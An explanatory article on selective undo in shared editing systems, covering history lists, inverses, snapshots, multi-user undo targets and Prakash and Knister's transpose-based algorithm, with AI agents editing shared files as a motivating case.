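# Selective undo when others have acted on a shared system since

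## How undo works, and what a shared system changes

The undo command reverses an earlier change to a document, a database or other stored state. In a program with one user, it normally reverses the latest change. Selective undo reverses one chosen earlier change and keeps the changes made after it.

Selective undo becomes necessary as soon as two people share a file. Suppose Ann changes the deadline in a project plan from 1 May to 15 May. Bob then corrects a misspelt name in another paragraph and adds a line telling the printer to expect the files on 8 May, a week before the deadline. Ann realises that the old date was right and presses undo. A program that reverses the latest change deletes Bob's line about the printer. A program that restores the file to its state before Ann's edit loses both of Bob's changes. A program that changes only the date leaves the printer expecting the files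 a week after the deadline.

Researchers on group editors began studying undo in shared systems in the early 1990s, when formal models of undo still covered only single-user systems, as Abowd and Dix (1992) noted in *Giving undo attention*. The problem has become pressing because of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools that change files, databases and other systems. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that several agents now routinely work in parallel on the same code repository, server cluster or document, and that their writes take effect as soon as they execute. In one measured run, an agent copied a faulty setting into a new object about two seconds before a second agent repaired the original. A wrong change can therefore spread before anyone has time to undo it.

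### The history list, the inverse and the snapshot

Most undo facilities keep a history list, the sequence of operations that led to the current state. An operation is one recorded change, such as an insertion, a commit or a database write. If the list is A B C D, performing those operations in order from the state before A produces the current state.

Undoing an operation requires its inverse, an operation that cancels it when applied directly afterward. The inverse of inserting a letter at position 10 is deleting the letter at position 10. Deletion is harder to invert because the command DelChar(10) records the position of the deleted character but not the character itself. Prakash and Knister, in *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, therefore store it as DelChar(10, c), where c is the deleted character. Gordon, Leeman and Lewis (1984), in *Concepts and Implications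 of Interactive Recovery*, gave the general reason. The command "change every a to b" turns both abcd and bacd into bbcd, so the original text cannot be recovered from the result and the command alone. The history has to hold more than the commands that the user typed.

An undo may have to reverse more than the user's own action, depending on what the operation did. In *A Temporal Model for Multi-Level Undo and Redo*, Edwards, Igarashi and colleagues describe an example from Flatland, an electronic whiteboard. When a user drew one stroke in a map, the program erased the stroke and drew two parallel lines for a street. That put four operations on the list: the stroke, its removal and the two lines. Undoing them one at a time would have shown the user half a street, so Edwards and colleagues grouped them and let one undo reverse all four. They also point out that an inverse is complete only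 if the programmer knew every side effect of the operation when writing it.

The other basic method, snapshot restore, saves a copy of the whole state and later replaces the current state with it, so it needs no inverses. The text editor GNU Emacs has both methods. Its undo command steps back through the recorded changes, while its revert-buffer command discards every change since the user last opened or saved the file. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) also has both. It logs each file that its own tools create, modify or delete, and a single command undoes the logged changes. It also takes a snapshot with the version-control program git at every step that changes files, and a second command restores each file that differs from the snapshot. On that description, the second command would also revert a file that somebody else had edited since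 the snapshot.

The two methods usually give the same result for a person working alone, but not in a shared file. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) saved a copy of a file, made an agent's edit, added a later edit in a separate paragraph and then restored the copy. The later edit was lost in all four test files. The files differed only in character set and line endings, so the four tests are roughly equivalent to one. Still, there is little reason to expect a different result, because restoring the copy replaces the whole file.

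### Four schemes for one user

Single-user programs use the history list for several kinds of undo. A list of five operations, A B C D E, is enough to show how they differ.

Single-step undo reverses E and stops. Early editors such as Bravo worked this way, and so did the Unix editor vi. A second undo usually brings E back instead of reversing D, because the program treats it as an undo of the first undo. According to the help pages of Vim, a descendant of vi, typing uu changes nothing in Vi-compatible mode but undoes two changes in Vim's own mode.

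Gordon and colleagues proved that the same undo key cannot both step back through a series of actions and reverse itself. Suppose the user does D, then E, then presses undo twice. If undo steps back through the series, the document must now be as it was before D. If undo reverses itself, the document must be as it was after E. *Reflections on Undo*, by Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, goes further and shows that an undo can always cancel whatever came immediately before it, including another undo, only in a system with at most two states. Suppose the user does either a or b from the same starting state and then presses undo, which restores that state in both cases. A second undo would have to bring back a in one case and b in the other, although by the rule the two situations are identical. In any larger system, undo has to treat itself differently from ordinary commands, and designers have chosen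 different ways of doing this.

Linear undo reverses operations one at a time, starting with the most recent, and can go back any number of steps. The programming system Interlisp used it. A pointer marks the next operation to undo. Each undo moves the pointer back one place, and the undone operations stay on the list, ready for redo. Suppose the user has done A B C D E, undoes E and D, and then does F. F goes in at the pointer, and the user can still redo D, which gives A B C F D with E waiting. The list does not include the undos themselves, though, so the user can return to A B C D E without F only by doing D and E again by hand. Most current software drops D and E from the redo list as soon as the user does F. *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers* (Stewen and Kleppmann, 2024) explains that there would otherwise be two possible futures to redo, and users would have to navigate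 a tree.

The undo, skip and redo scheme, which Vitter introduced in *US&R* (1984), keeps the history as a tree. For example, C may be followed by D and E on one branch and by F on another, and the user can go back to C and take either. The skip command lets the user pass over an operation while redoing the ones after it. If a redo or skip is ambiguous, the program lists the possible meanings and asks the user to choose. Vim also keeps an undo tree, which Stewen and Kleppmann call unusual. Its users can move to the text as it stood some number of changes, minutes or file writes ago.

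History undo, the Emacs scheme, keeps one list of operations and adds to it even when the user undoes something. Undoing E appends its inverse, written E⁻¹, which gives A B C D E E⁻¹. E⁻¹ then counts as an ordinary operation. If the user does F and then presses undo twice, the first press appends F⁻¹ and the second cancels E⁻¹ by doing E again, which gives A B C D E E⁻¹ F F⁻¹ E. In Emacs any other command, even a cursor movement, ends a run of undos, and after that the user can undo the undos. (A variant, undo-only, keeps going backwards without restoring what the user has just undone.) Emacs removes only the oldest records, and by default it starts to do so when the list passes 160,000 bytes.

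| Scheme | States within reach from A B C D E | Removing C alone |
|---|---|---|
| Single-step undo | A B C D | Impossible |
| Linear undo | Every earlier state on the current line | Undo E, D and C, then do D and E again by hand |
| Undo, skip and redo | Every earlier state on every branch | Undo E, D and C, skip C, redo D and E |
| History undo | Every earlier state, including those the user has since undone | Undo E, D and C, then do D and E again by hand |

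The last column is the hard one because removing C alone produces A B D E, a state the document has never been in. The other requests in the table only restore states that the history already covers. Even with a skip command, the program has to undo D and E and then put them back. Prakash and Knister warn that simply redoing them may give an incorrect or unexpected result, since the user performed them on a document that contained C.

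### What sharing adds

In a group editor, the list contains operations by several people. Prakash and Knister use the example history A1 B1 A2 B2 B3, where Ann performed the A operations and other people performed the B operations. Ann wants to undo only A2. With any of the four schemes, her first undo removes B3 instead. Under undo, skip and redo, she could undo back through A2 and then redo B2 and B3, but her colleagues would see their work disappear and return for no apparent reason.

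Ann's undo key might do one of three things. Global undo reverses the last operation by anyone, which is B3. Local undo reverses the user's own last operation, which is A2. Selective undo reverses one chosen earlier operation, whoever performed it, and keeps the later ones. Prakash and Knister attach attributes such as the user's name and the time to each operation on the list, so a program can select by author, period or region of the document. Selection by region is useful even to one person. When an Emacs user has marked a stretch of text, undo reverses the latest change inside it and keeps newer changes elsewhere.

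Commercial software mostly uses local undo. Stewen and Kleppmann tried Google Sheets, Google Slides, the online versions of Excel and PowerPoint, Figma and Miro, and found it in all of them except Miro, which blocks a user's undo once someone else has changed the same item. They think this is because users can't be assumed to know about any changes but their own. If Ann recolours a rectangle on one page and Bob then recolours another on a different page, a global undo by Ann changes Bob's rectangle. Ann sees nothing happen, and Bob sees a colour revert for no apparent reason.

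However, local undo does not always protect Bob. Suppose Ann turns a black rectangle red and Bob then turns it green. In the programs with local undo, Ann's undo replaces Bob's green with black, the colour before her own last operation. A rule about whose operation to reverse does not determine what should happen to later operations.

Prakash and Knister divide selective undo into three problems: choosing the operation to undo, finding the operation that now cancels it, and dealing with later work that depends on it. A system can solve one of these problems and still fail at another.

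Which operation an undo reverses depends partly on timing. Choudhary and Dewan, in *A General Multi-User Undo/Redo Model*, describe two people editing a budget in their system Suite, which at first applied global undo. One of them accidentally changes the total and decides to undo it. Before the undo keystroke arrives, the other user selects the field for indirect costs and hides it. The undo then reverses the hiding, and the wrong total stays. Choudhary and Dewan let users mark the command they mean, which takes an extra step. Suite then undoes everything back to the marked command, skips it and restores the rest, much as Vitter's scheme would, without checking for conflicts between the commands.

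Finding the operation that cancels a change is difficult because later edits can move the affected text. If the text is abcd and one user inserts x at position 4, it becomes abcxd. Another user then inserts y at position 1, which gives yabcxd. The first user now wants to remove the x. The inverse of the original insertion is "delete the character at position 4", which was correct directly after the insertion but would now delete c, because x has moved to position 5. Prakash and Knister's remedy is to work out how the operations in between have shifted the position.

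Adjusting positions cannot solve the problem of dependent work. A later operation depends on an earlier one if it needs, used or was motivated by its result. Prakash and Knister give the example of a circle of radius 6. One operation doubles the radius to 12, and the next sets it to 4. Undoing only the doubling halves the current radius to 2, a size the circle has never had. A user who undoes both operations gets a radius of 6 by starting with the later one and 12 by starting with the earlier one. Researchers disagree about which radius would be right after undoing only the doubling.

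The damage can also go unnoticed. Waghmare and Sufi had a tool create a database table, added a row to it as a later user might, and then applied the natural inverse, dropping the table. This also deleted the row. The database looked as it had before the tool acted, so a check comparing the result with the starting state would have passed.

Databases mostly avoid this by hiding unfinished work. As Prakash and Knister point out, other transactions usually cannot see a transaction's changes until it commits, and after that nobody can abort it. In a shared document, everyone sees a change immediately and can still ask to reverse it much later, after others have relied on it. Bob's line about the printer relies on Ann's date but doesn't overlap any of the text Ann changed, so a program that compares positions finds no conflict. The history list doesn't record that Bob got 8 May by counting back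 a week from Ann's date.

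## Which state should undoing one change produce?

An undo command needs a target state for the document. If nothing has happened since the unwanted change, the target is the state just before it. Once other people have added work, there are at least four reasonable targets, and designers have chosen different ones.

Prakash and Knister assume that people who undo an operation want the as-if-never state, the one the document would have reached if that operation had never happened and all the others had. Several other undo schemes of the early 1990s ran the operation's inverse on the current document, as long as the inverse could still run. Most of the office and design programs that Stewen and Kleppmann tried restore the value that was in place before the user's own change. Abowd and Dix came to regard undo as a user's intention rather than a system command, so for them undo should produce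 whatever the user meant to recover.

### A circle and a priority field

In the earlier circle example, suppose Ann doubled the radius from 6 to 12, Bob then set it to 4, and Ann now wants to undo her change. If she had never touched the circle, Bob would still have set the radius to 4, so the as-if-never radius is 4 and her undo changes nothing on the screen. Applying the inverse of doubling halves the current radius to 2. Restoring the value from before her change gives 6. Ann might have meant any of these.

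Prakash and Knister object to a result of 2 because the circle was never that size. That objection isn't decisive, because selective undo often has to produce states that have never existed. Their stronger objection is that, with inverses, undoing both operations ends at 6 or 12, depending on which is undone first. Programs that restore earlier values have the same problem. Ann's undo gives 6 and Bob's gives 12, so the final size depends on who undoes last. As-if-never undo ends at 6 in either order.

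In practice, Prakash and Knister's method would refuse Ann's request. In the simple drawing program they use as an illustration, any two operations on the same circle conflict, so Ann cannot undo the doubling while Bob's later change stands. That caution makes sense because the answer 4 is right only if Bob would still have chosen 4 for a smaller circle, and the history list can't show whether he would.

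The second example comes from the developers of Replicache, a toolkit for building collaborative web applications. An issue in a bug tracker has priority 3. User A changes it to 0, user B changes it to 5, and A presses undo. The developers' answer is 3, the value before A's change. The inverse also gives 3, because it puts back the value that A replaced. The as-if-never value is 5, since without A's change B would have gone straight from 3 to 5. A would then see no effect from the undo, and B's value would remain.

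| Target | Circle, after Ann undoes the doubling | Priority, after A presses undo |
|---|---|---|
| As-if-never state | 4 | 5 |
| Inverse applied now | 2 | 3 |
| Earlier value | 6 | 3 |
| What the user meant | Depends on Ann | Depends on A |

If A next presses redo, the Replicache developers want the priority to return to 5, because that was the state before the undo. Their toolkit set it to 0 at the time, since it fixed the effect of a redo when A made the change, not when A undid it. They took from the design program Figma the rule that pressing undo several times and then redo equally often, with nothing else in between, must leave the document as it was. Stewen and Kleppmann adopt the same rule under the name undo redo neutrality. They point out that users often step back to look at a past version and then want the latest one again without having changed anything. The rule doesn't help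 to choose which state an undo should produce, because as-if-never undo also satisfies it, with the priority at 5 throughout.

Designers who agree that undo should restore an earlier value can still disagree about which one. In a longer example from Replicache, a field contains the word cantaloupe. One user sets it to blue and a collaborator sets it to sausage. The user's undo brings back cantaloupe, and the collaborator then writes burrito. The user's redo replaces burrito with sausage, an older value from the same collaborator. If the user undoes again, the Replicache rule restores burrito, the value just before the redo. Stewen and Kleppmann's algorithm would restore cantaloupe, because after a redo it puts the original change back on the list of things to undo.

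### When the order does not matter

Local undo has a precise meaning in some cases. In *Moving Between Contexts*, Dix explains a result that he and Abowd had reached with a formal model. Alison performs operation a, Brian performs operation b, and Alison presses undo. If doing b first and a second would have produced the same state, the program can treat Alison's operation as the last one, which Dix calls rewriting history. Undoing the last operation is straightforward, and it leaves the state that Brian's operation alone would have produced.

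To write the condition down, let s₀ be the state before either of them acted, and let doit(x, s) be the state that results from performing x in state s. Alison's undo is well defined if

doit(a, doit(b, s₀)) = doit(b, doit(a, s₀))

Operations that satisfy this equation commute at s₀ but need not commute in other states. Suppose one command doubles a circle's radius and another reduces any radius above 10 to 10. Starting from 3, they give 6 in either order. Starting from 6, they give 10 if the doubling comes first and 12 if it comes second. A program that required commuting in every state would be safe, but it would not undo the doubling even for a circle whose radius started at 3.

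Neither worked example meets the condition. Doubling the circle and then setting it to 4 gives 4, while setting it to 4 and then doubling it gives 8. The priority ends at 5 in one order and 0 in the other.

Even when changes commute, the possible target states for an undo can differ. Suppose a stock count stands at 10, then Ann adds 1 and Bob adds 5, which makes 16. If Ann undoes her addition, the as-if-never count is 15, and subtracting 1 also gives 15. Restoring the value from before her change would set the count to 10 and erase Bob's addition. Restoring earlier values is therefore risky even where the formal result gives a clear answer.

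Designers can arrange for more operations to commute. They can lock part of a document while somebody works on it, or divide the document into separate objects. In a drawing program, each shape can have its own colour, position, width and height, so a change to one attribute commutes with a change to another. Free text is the hardest case, because an insertion shifts everything after it.

### The same operation in a different state

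The trouble with text led Dix to conclude that the condition itself was flawed. His example is a sentence with two gaps, "Alison is … and Brian is …". Alison inserts "beautiful" after character 24, which fills Brian's gap, and Brian then inserts "adorable" after character 10. The result is "Alison is adorable and Brian is beautiful." If the same two commands run in the other order, the sentence begins "Alison is adorable and Bbeautifulrian", because Brian's eight letters have pushed the second gap from position 24 to 32.

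These two insertions do not commute under the equation, so Alison's undo has no defined result, even though almost anybody would say their order makes no difference. The obvious fix is to rewrite Alison's command to insert after character 32. Dix admits that this is a kind of cheating, since the rewritten command is a different operation that happens to have the same effect.

The deeper problem is that Alison chose her position in a document without Brian's word, and Brian chose his in a document that already had Alison's. Neither command has to make sense in the other document. Dix therefore replaces "a then b equals b then a" with

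a b = b′ a′

Here b′ is Brian's operation translated into the state before Alison acted, and a′ is Alison's operation translated into the state after b′. When Alison undoes her change, the document should be in the state that b′ alone produces. Some pairs of operations can't be sensibly translated, so undoing one of them has no clear result.

How to translate an operation depends on how one describes it. In Dix's example, a person who faces east in the morning could do the same thing in the evening by facing east again or by facing the sun, which is now in the west. A mouse click can likewise be described as a click at screen position 117, 523, a click on the delete button, a deletion of the selected text, or the removal of characters 573 to 597. All of these are correct at the moment of the click, but later the window may have moved, the button may do something else, the user may have selected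 other text, or somebody may have typed before character 573.

A description of a change can depend on the state even when it looks independent of it. "Set the salary of employee 573 to £17,000" contains no positions, but its meaning depends on who has that number. If the previous change gave the number 573 to the person who used to be employee 235, moving the salary change ahead of it would set the wrong person's salary.

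The same point explains part of the disagreement about the circle. If the program recorded Ann's operation as "double the radius", its inverse gives 2. If it recorded "change the radius from 6 to 12", the inverse gives 6. Bob's operation can also be described in more than one way. If he typed 4, he would presumably have typed 4 for the smaller circle too. If he dragged the edge inwards until the circle was a third as wide, the best equivalent for a circle of radius 6 might be a radius of 2. So even people who agree that undo should produce the as-if-never state can disagree about the radius.

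The new equation does not determine the translation either. Let b′ mean "do a, then b", and let a′ do nothing. Then a b = b′ a′ holds for any two operations, but Alison's undo leaves both adjectives in place. Dix excludes this by requiring b′ to behave like b everywhere outside the area that a changed. There is no general rule close to the change, so the designer has to write special rules by hand or declare a conflict. For undo, Dix thinks it is probably best to report the conflict instead of guessing.

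The best description is arguably the one the user has in mind. But Dix cites evidence that users and designers disagree about what an undo covers, at least in how they group actions. Users also differ from one another, so there is "no gold standard".

### Dependencies that no history list records

In the cases so far, the later operation changed the same object or moved the same text. Prakash and Knister describe a harder case. One person edits a paper's abstract, and another reads the new abstract and changes a different part of the paper because of it. The first person then wants the old abstract back. The two edits don't overlap and they commute, but restoring the old abstract would leave the other part of the paper written to fit the abstract that was removed.

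The designer has to decide whether the system should treat such edits as conflicting. If it does, the first person can't undo their edit to the abstract without also undoing a colleague's work elsewhere. If it doesn't, the undo succeeds and nobody learns about the mismatch. Prakash and Knister say the answer depends partly on what users expect, and in a text editor they would let the undo go ahead.

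Here the as-if-never state becomes ambiguous. Bob's line tells the printer to expect the files on 8 May, a week before Ann's new deadline. If Ann had left the deadline at 1 May, Bob would presumably have written 24 April. A program that removes Ann's operation and keeps Bob's as recorded leaves the line at 8 May. Either date could belong to the state without Ann's change, depending on whether that state should reflect what Bob would have done differently.

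Prakash and Knister's formal rule has the same ambiguity. It requires the translated version of a later operation to be what "would have been executed" without the earlier one. If that means what Bob would have done, the result is 24 April. Their algorithm applies the rule to the editing system, so it adjusts positions and leaves the content alone. They acknowledge that nobody can verify this property formally, because it depends on an assumption about how users view their edits.

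A program can detect some of these dependencies if its designer describes them in advance. Edwards, in *Flexible Conflict Detection and Management In Collaborative Applications*, gives several examples of conflicts that come from the meaning of an application rather than from overlapping edits. In a drawing, moving a figure no longer makes sense if the figure disappears earlier in the history. An office layout program may forbid furniture to overlap, and a flowchart editor may require a path from the starting node to every other node. Undo can easily break such rules. If Ann moves a desk, Bob puts a chair in the space it left, and Ann undoes her move, the desk lands on the chair, although neither of them touched the other's furniture.

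In Edwards's toolkit, Timewarp, the application programmer lists which types of action can clash and how, and the toolkit looks for those clashes. The application can resolve a clash, forbid it or let it stand. This would catch the desk and the chair but not the abstract, because the toolkit needs to record only actions that change the shared document, and reading doesn't change it. A program could also log what each person had on the screen, but that would show only that Bob could have seen Ann's deadline, not that he counted back from it.

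### Whether to refuse an undo

Abowd and Dix recommend that, in doubtful cases, a system should not prevent users from undoing an operation if they could achieve the same effect through normal editing. Anyone who can edit the abstract can retype the old version, so refusing the undo would create extra typing without protecting the rest of the paper.

Prakash and Knister found support for the principle in DistEdit, their toolkit for building group text editors. At first DistEdit treated edits to neighbouring characters as conflicts. Suppose Ann deleted a passage one character at a time and Bob then typed something right after it. Ann could not undo her last deletion, because Bob's text was next to it, and she could not undo the earlier ones, because each conflicted with the next. Even someone working alone who deleted a paragraph and then added a few characters to the start of the next one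 could not bring the paragraph back with undo for that region. In most cases the users saw no reason for the refusal. Prakash and Knister concluded that an editor should treat operations as conflicting only where it has to. Where a conflict remained, DistEdit told the user and let them go on to the next older operation.

The principle works well for text, but it only partly settles Ann's request about the circle. She can set any radius she likes, so the principle rules out refusing her request but can't help choose between radii of 2, 4 and 6.

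It also overlooks a difference between undoing and editing. To set the priority back to 3 by hand, user A has to go to the field and will see B's 5 there. With the undo key, A can replace the 5 without noticing it. Both actions produce the same state, but when editing by hand, A has chosen to overwrite B's value.

The principle can give a poor result in a database. Anyone with the right permissions could drop the table in Waghmare and Sufi's test by hand, so under the principle the undo should go ahead, even though the person undoing the change may have no copy of the row added later. The principle suits group editors, which Abowd and Dix were writing about, because users there can usually see and retype what they lose. Elsewhere it is at most an argument against refusing the undo outright, and the system could still warn the user first.

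The principle fits their view of undo as an intention. Mancini and colleagues also stress the difference between what undo means to the user and the function the system provides. A person who wants the old deadline back can press a key or retype the date. *Human-Computer Interaction*, the textbook by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, similarly defines recoverability as the ability to reach a desired goal after recognising an error. Backward recovery returns to an earlier state, while forward recovery accepts the current state and works from there towards the goal. Sometimes only forward recovery is possible. For example, if a sneeze knocks down a house of cards, the builder can't reverse the fall and has to rebuild.

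Dix writes in *Undo and History* that the formal analysis of multi-user undo confirmed that "some nasty cases will always remain". He and Abowd therefore suggested that designers concentrate on supporting users' own efforts to undo things. For the priority field, a program could show A that the value was 3 before the change and that B has since chosen 5, then let A decide. The program then avoids guessing wrong, but this takes more of A's attention than a single keystroke and only works if somebody is there to decide.

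### What people expect when they press undo

If the right result depends on what users mean, it seems natural to ask them. There is little evidence, and most of it concerns which operations an undo should apply to rather than what value should result when two people have changed the same thing.

Prakash and Knister offered both local and global undo in DistEdit and report that global undo was often confusing because users usually didn't know what others had just done, which is much the same reason Stewen and Kleppmann give. When two people acted at the same moment, there was no single last action. Global undo was still somewhat useful when a group wanted to discard all its recent changes together, or when everybody was looking at the same passage and making changes one at a time. Prakash and Knister built the system themselves and call this experience preliminary.

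In a preliminary study in 2012, the research group mi lab found that people working side by side at an interactive whiteboard expected regional undo rather than global or personal undo. Regional undo reverses the latest changes in one area, regardless of who made them. Rendl's thesis on the same problem, *Regionales Undo/Redo für Multi-User-Anwendungen auf großen interaktiven Oberflächen*, makes the slightly weaker claim that users mostly expected regional undo.

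The group then compared three ways of choosing the region automatically. The first clustered nearby items and picked the cluster closest to the palette with the undo button. The second used the part of the board where the user was working. The third used the user's field of view, which the system estimated from their distance to the board with a Kinect, Microsoft's motion-tracking camera. Participants liked the field of view best, while clustering led to the most errors. That preference fits the complaints about global undo in DistEdit, since an undo limited to what users can see won't surprise them with changes elsewhere. But people at a whiteboard can also see and talk to each other, whereas someone editing a document remotely can't be sure that a colleague has noticed an undo, even if both have the same paragraph on screen.

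A newer experiment shows how much the answer depends on the task. In *Just Undo It* (Rasch, Perzl and colleagues, 2024), 32 people worked in pairs to build towers of blocks in virtual reality, with four minutes for each attempt. In half the attempts the partners built one tower together, and in the other half they built separate towers on either side of a transparent wall. They had either no undo or an undo that applied to a single selected block, to their own actions, or to everybody's actions.

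When the partners worked separately, undoing everybody's actions made them feel they disturbed each other. One participant complained that the other player "was constantly undermining my efforts with their undo". For separate work, people preferred undoing only their own actions, both in how much they enjoyed it and in how keen they were to use it again. For joint work, undoing everybody's actions got higher ratings, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

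Participants found selective undo more frustrating than the other two kinds and less helpful for recovering from mistakes. Towers mostly collapsed as a whole, so putting one block back did not help much. Rasch and colleagues attribute the result to the task and their implementation, not to the idea of selective undo. Their version returned one block to its earlier position, which is the earlier-value target in physical form, but did not repair the consequences of the mistake. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about selective undo in documents, where changing a word rarely disrupts the rest of the page. It is better evidence that people don't want to reverse an operation alone when later operations depend on it as closely as blocks in a tower.

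Rasch and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a person's own action. If Ann's block knocks over Bob's, for example, the fall of Bob's block could count as something Ann did. They counted only the blocks that a person had moved directly. Including the consequences would have blurred the line between undoing one's own actions and undoing everybody's. The data can't settle this question, because the researchers had to choose a definition before collecting any.

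Participants with undo also said that they felt less afraid of mistakes, more willing to take risks and more successful, but when they worked separately their towers were not reliably taller. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996) had warned in *Alas I am Undone* that users who take more risks make more mistakes, some of which may not be undoable. Someone who trusts an undo key in a shared document may not find out that a change can't be undone until others have built on it.

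Studies of people who work with AI report more caution. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, interviewed ten people who regularly make slides and use AI tools for them. Four said they feared irreversible damage to finished work, and three recalled an AI edit that had corrupted a diagram, an animation trigger or a linked chart that they then had to rebuild. As a result, participants kept AI away from mature documents. They wanted an undo that reverses an AI edit completely or not at all, and said it would make them more willing to use AI in the late stages of editing.

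When one person works alone with an AI, the right target is clearly the state before the AI acted. Fu and colleagues built a system that saves a snapshot before every write and checks that an undo restores the file byte for byte. In a shared deck, the same restoration would delete whatever a colleague had added since the snapshot.

*Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) comes closer to the shared case, with several people and AI agents working in one document. Participants worried more about control than recovery. One said, "You're always afraid that some changes will happen to your documents." Some preferred to start an agent by hand and liked it when the agent's output stayed within the text they had selected. As at the whiteboard, people wanted changes to stay where they were looking.

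Neither study settles who counts as the author of an agent's edit. If Ann asks an agent to tidy a paragraph, she may expect her undo key to reverse the edit, although the history list may record the agent as its author. If the agent acts on a standing instruction from the whole team, local undo gives no particular person the right to reverse the edit.

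## Selective undo by moving an operation past later ones

To undo Ann's operation and reach the as-if-never state, a program must find the command that produces that state from the current document. If her operation were the last on the history list, that command would be its inverse. Prakash and Knister's method therefore rewrites a temporary copy of the list so that her operation comes last. The rewritten copy leads to the same document as the original list, so the inverse of its last entry is the command the program needs. Other users see only the final change.

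### Conflict, Transpose and Inverse

The algorithm knows nothing about text or drawings. The developer of each application has to supply that knowledge in three functions:

- Conflict(A, B) takes two neighbouring operations on the list, A followed by B, and returns true if the program cannot swap them. If A draws a circle and B resizes it, they conflict, because nobody can resize a circle that doesn't exist yet.
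- Transpose(A, B) swaps two operations that don't conflict. It returns the pair (B′, A′), in which B′ comes first, and adjusts their parameters where necessary.
- Inverse(A) returns the inverse, A⁻¹.

The definition of conflict changed as the work went on. In their 1992 account of the method, *Undoing Actions in Collaborative Work*, Prakash and Knister said that two operations conflict if the later one depends on the earlier one and is not meaningful without it. By that definition, Bob's line about the printer arguably conflicts with Ann's new deadline. Under the later definition it doesn't, because the program can swap the two edits. The later definition misses more conflicts, but a program can apply it.

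Transpose and Inverse must also satisfy seven requirements. In the table, S is the state before the operations, S·A·B is the state after A and then B, and I is an operation that does nothing.

| In short | Requirement | Why undo needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Same document | S·A·B = S·B′·A′ | The rewritten list must lead to the document that everybody now sees |
| As if never | B′ is what the system would have executed in place of B without A, and A′ is what it would have executed in place of A after B′ | Removing A′ must leave the document as it would have been without A |
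| Swapping back | Transpose(B′, A′) = (A, B) | Swapping two operations twice must change nothing |
| Empty operation | Transpose(A, I) = (I, A) | Moving past an operation that does nothing must not alter A |
| Either route | An earlier operation C turns into the same operation whether it moves past A and B or past B′ and A′ | The command that undoes C must not depend on how the program happens to order the later operations |
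| Cancelling | S·X·X⁻¹ = S | An operation followed by its inverse must leave the document as it was |
| No trace | If A becomes A′ on moving past X, A′ becomes A again on moving past X⁻¹ | Work that somebody did and then undid must not affect the undo of A |

The same-document requirement is Dix's equation a b = b′ a′. The equation allows some useless translations, which the as-if-never requirement rules out. Nobody can verify the as-if-never requirement formally, but a developer can check the requirements on swapping back, empty operations and either route. Prakash and Knister say these should all follow from the as-if-never requirement in a careful design, so a Transpose function that breaks one of them is probably wrong, even if it always reproduces the current document.

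In a drawing program, Transpose is usually trivial because operations on different shapes can swap order without adjustment, as long as they use absolute coordinates.

### Moving A to the end of the list

Take a document in state S and the history list A B C. Ann wants to undo A, and none of the operations conflict.

1. The algorithm computes Transpose(A, B) = (B′, A′). The temporary list is now B′ A′ C.
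2. It computes Transpose(A′, C) = (C′, A″). The temporary list is now B′ C′ A″.
3. It executes the inverse of A″ on the real document.

If A had conflicted with B, or A′ with C, the undo would have stopped there. Otherwise the same-document requirement guarantees that

S·A·B·C = S·B′·A′·C = S·B′·C′·A″

Executing the inverse of A″ cancels the last term, by the cancelling requirement:

S·B′·C′·A″·A″⁻¹ = S·B′·C′

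The as-if-never requirement means that B′ and C′ are the operations the system would have executed if Ann had never done A, so the document is in the state she wanted. The real history list becomes A B C A″⁻¹, as under history undo, so Ann can also undo her undo.

The text example from the first section, in which insertions of x at position 4 and then y at position 1 turned abcd into yabcxd, works the same way. For two insertions where the later one is further to the left, Transpose leaves the later one alone and adds 1 to the position of the earlier one:

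Transpose(InsChar(4, x), InsChar(1, y)) = (InsChar(1, y), InsChar(5, x))

The inverse of InsChar(5, x) is DelChar(5, x), which removes the x and leaves yabcd. Inserting y into the original abcd gives the same result.

Suppose a third user had deleted the b at position 3 of yabcxd before the undo, which gives yacxd. Moving InsChar(5, x) past DelChar(3, b) lowers its position to 4, so the program deletes the character at position 4 and leaves yacd. The inverse of the recorded command, DelChar(4), would also have worked here, but only because the two later edits shifted the x by one place in opposite directions.

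Prakash and Knister use the same movement in reverse for regional undo. Operations on the list refer to the region's earlier positions, so the program can't compare them directly with the user's current selection. It adds a dummy operation covering the selection to the end of the temporary list and moves it backwards. Each step converts the selection to its position in the document one operation earlier. The first operation that conflicts with the dummy is the latest change in the region.

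### Operations that somebody has already undone

The three-step version can refuse undos that it should allow. Suppose Ann draws a circle, Bob enlarges it, and Carol moves a square elsewhere on the page. Bob then undoes his enlargement, and Ann wants to undo drawing the circle. The algorithm stops when her operation reaches Bob's enlargement, because the two conflict, even though the enlargement no longer affects the document.

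The full algorithm therefore stores a pointer from each undone operation to the operation that undid it. When Ann's operation conflicts with a later operation that has such a pointer, the algorithm moves the later operation forward until it is next to its undo, then deletes both from the temporary list. If the later operation conflicts with another operation on the way, somebody must have already undone that one, because otherwise the later operation's undo would have failed. The algorithm first deletes that other operation and its undo in the same way. The request fails only if there is a conflict with an operation that nobody has undone.

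Prakash and Knister prove that if the functions meet the requirements, any series of undos leaves a list that reduces to the one that would have existed without the undone operations. If two neighbouring operations can go in either order, undoing both gives the same document whichever is undone first, unlike in the circle example. A user can't accidentally undo the same operation twice, because the algorithm never moves an operation past its own undo. An editor can also discard the oldest part of the history and still undo the rest, since the algorithm uses only what came after the chosen operation.

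### How long an undo takes

Moving the chosen operation to the end of the list takes at most n swaps, where n is the number of later operations. Removing undone pairs is slower, because there may be many pairs and an operation may have to move past most of the list to reach its undo. In the worst case, the time grows with n². Prakash and Knister noticed occasional delays in the version of Emacs they built on their toolkit DistEdit, compared with ordinary Emacs.

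The delay was hard to justify when only one person was editing. Ordinary Emacs undoes an operation in the same short time however long the history is. Prakash and Knister got this speed back with undo blocks, stretches of the list that cancel out, such as D E E⁻¹ D⁻¹. A program can skip a block when it undoes anything earlier. Keeping track of blocks takes little work. When the user undoes an operation, it starts a block if it is last on the list or if a block fills the rest of the list after it. Someone who edits alone and steps backwards produces only such blocks, so the algorithm never has to move anything.

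With several people at work, blocks may be rare, because other users' edits come between an operation and its undo. The worst case then improves only with what Prakash and Knister call a pure transpose function, one that never has to rewrite an operation. The program can then remove all undone pairs in one pass, without moving or changing the operations in between, and the time grows only in proportion to n. Drawing programs can usually use such a function, but text editors that record positions can't.

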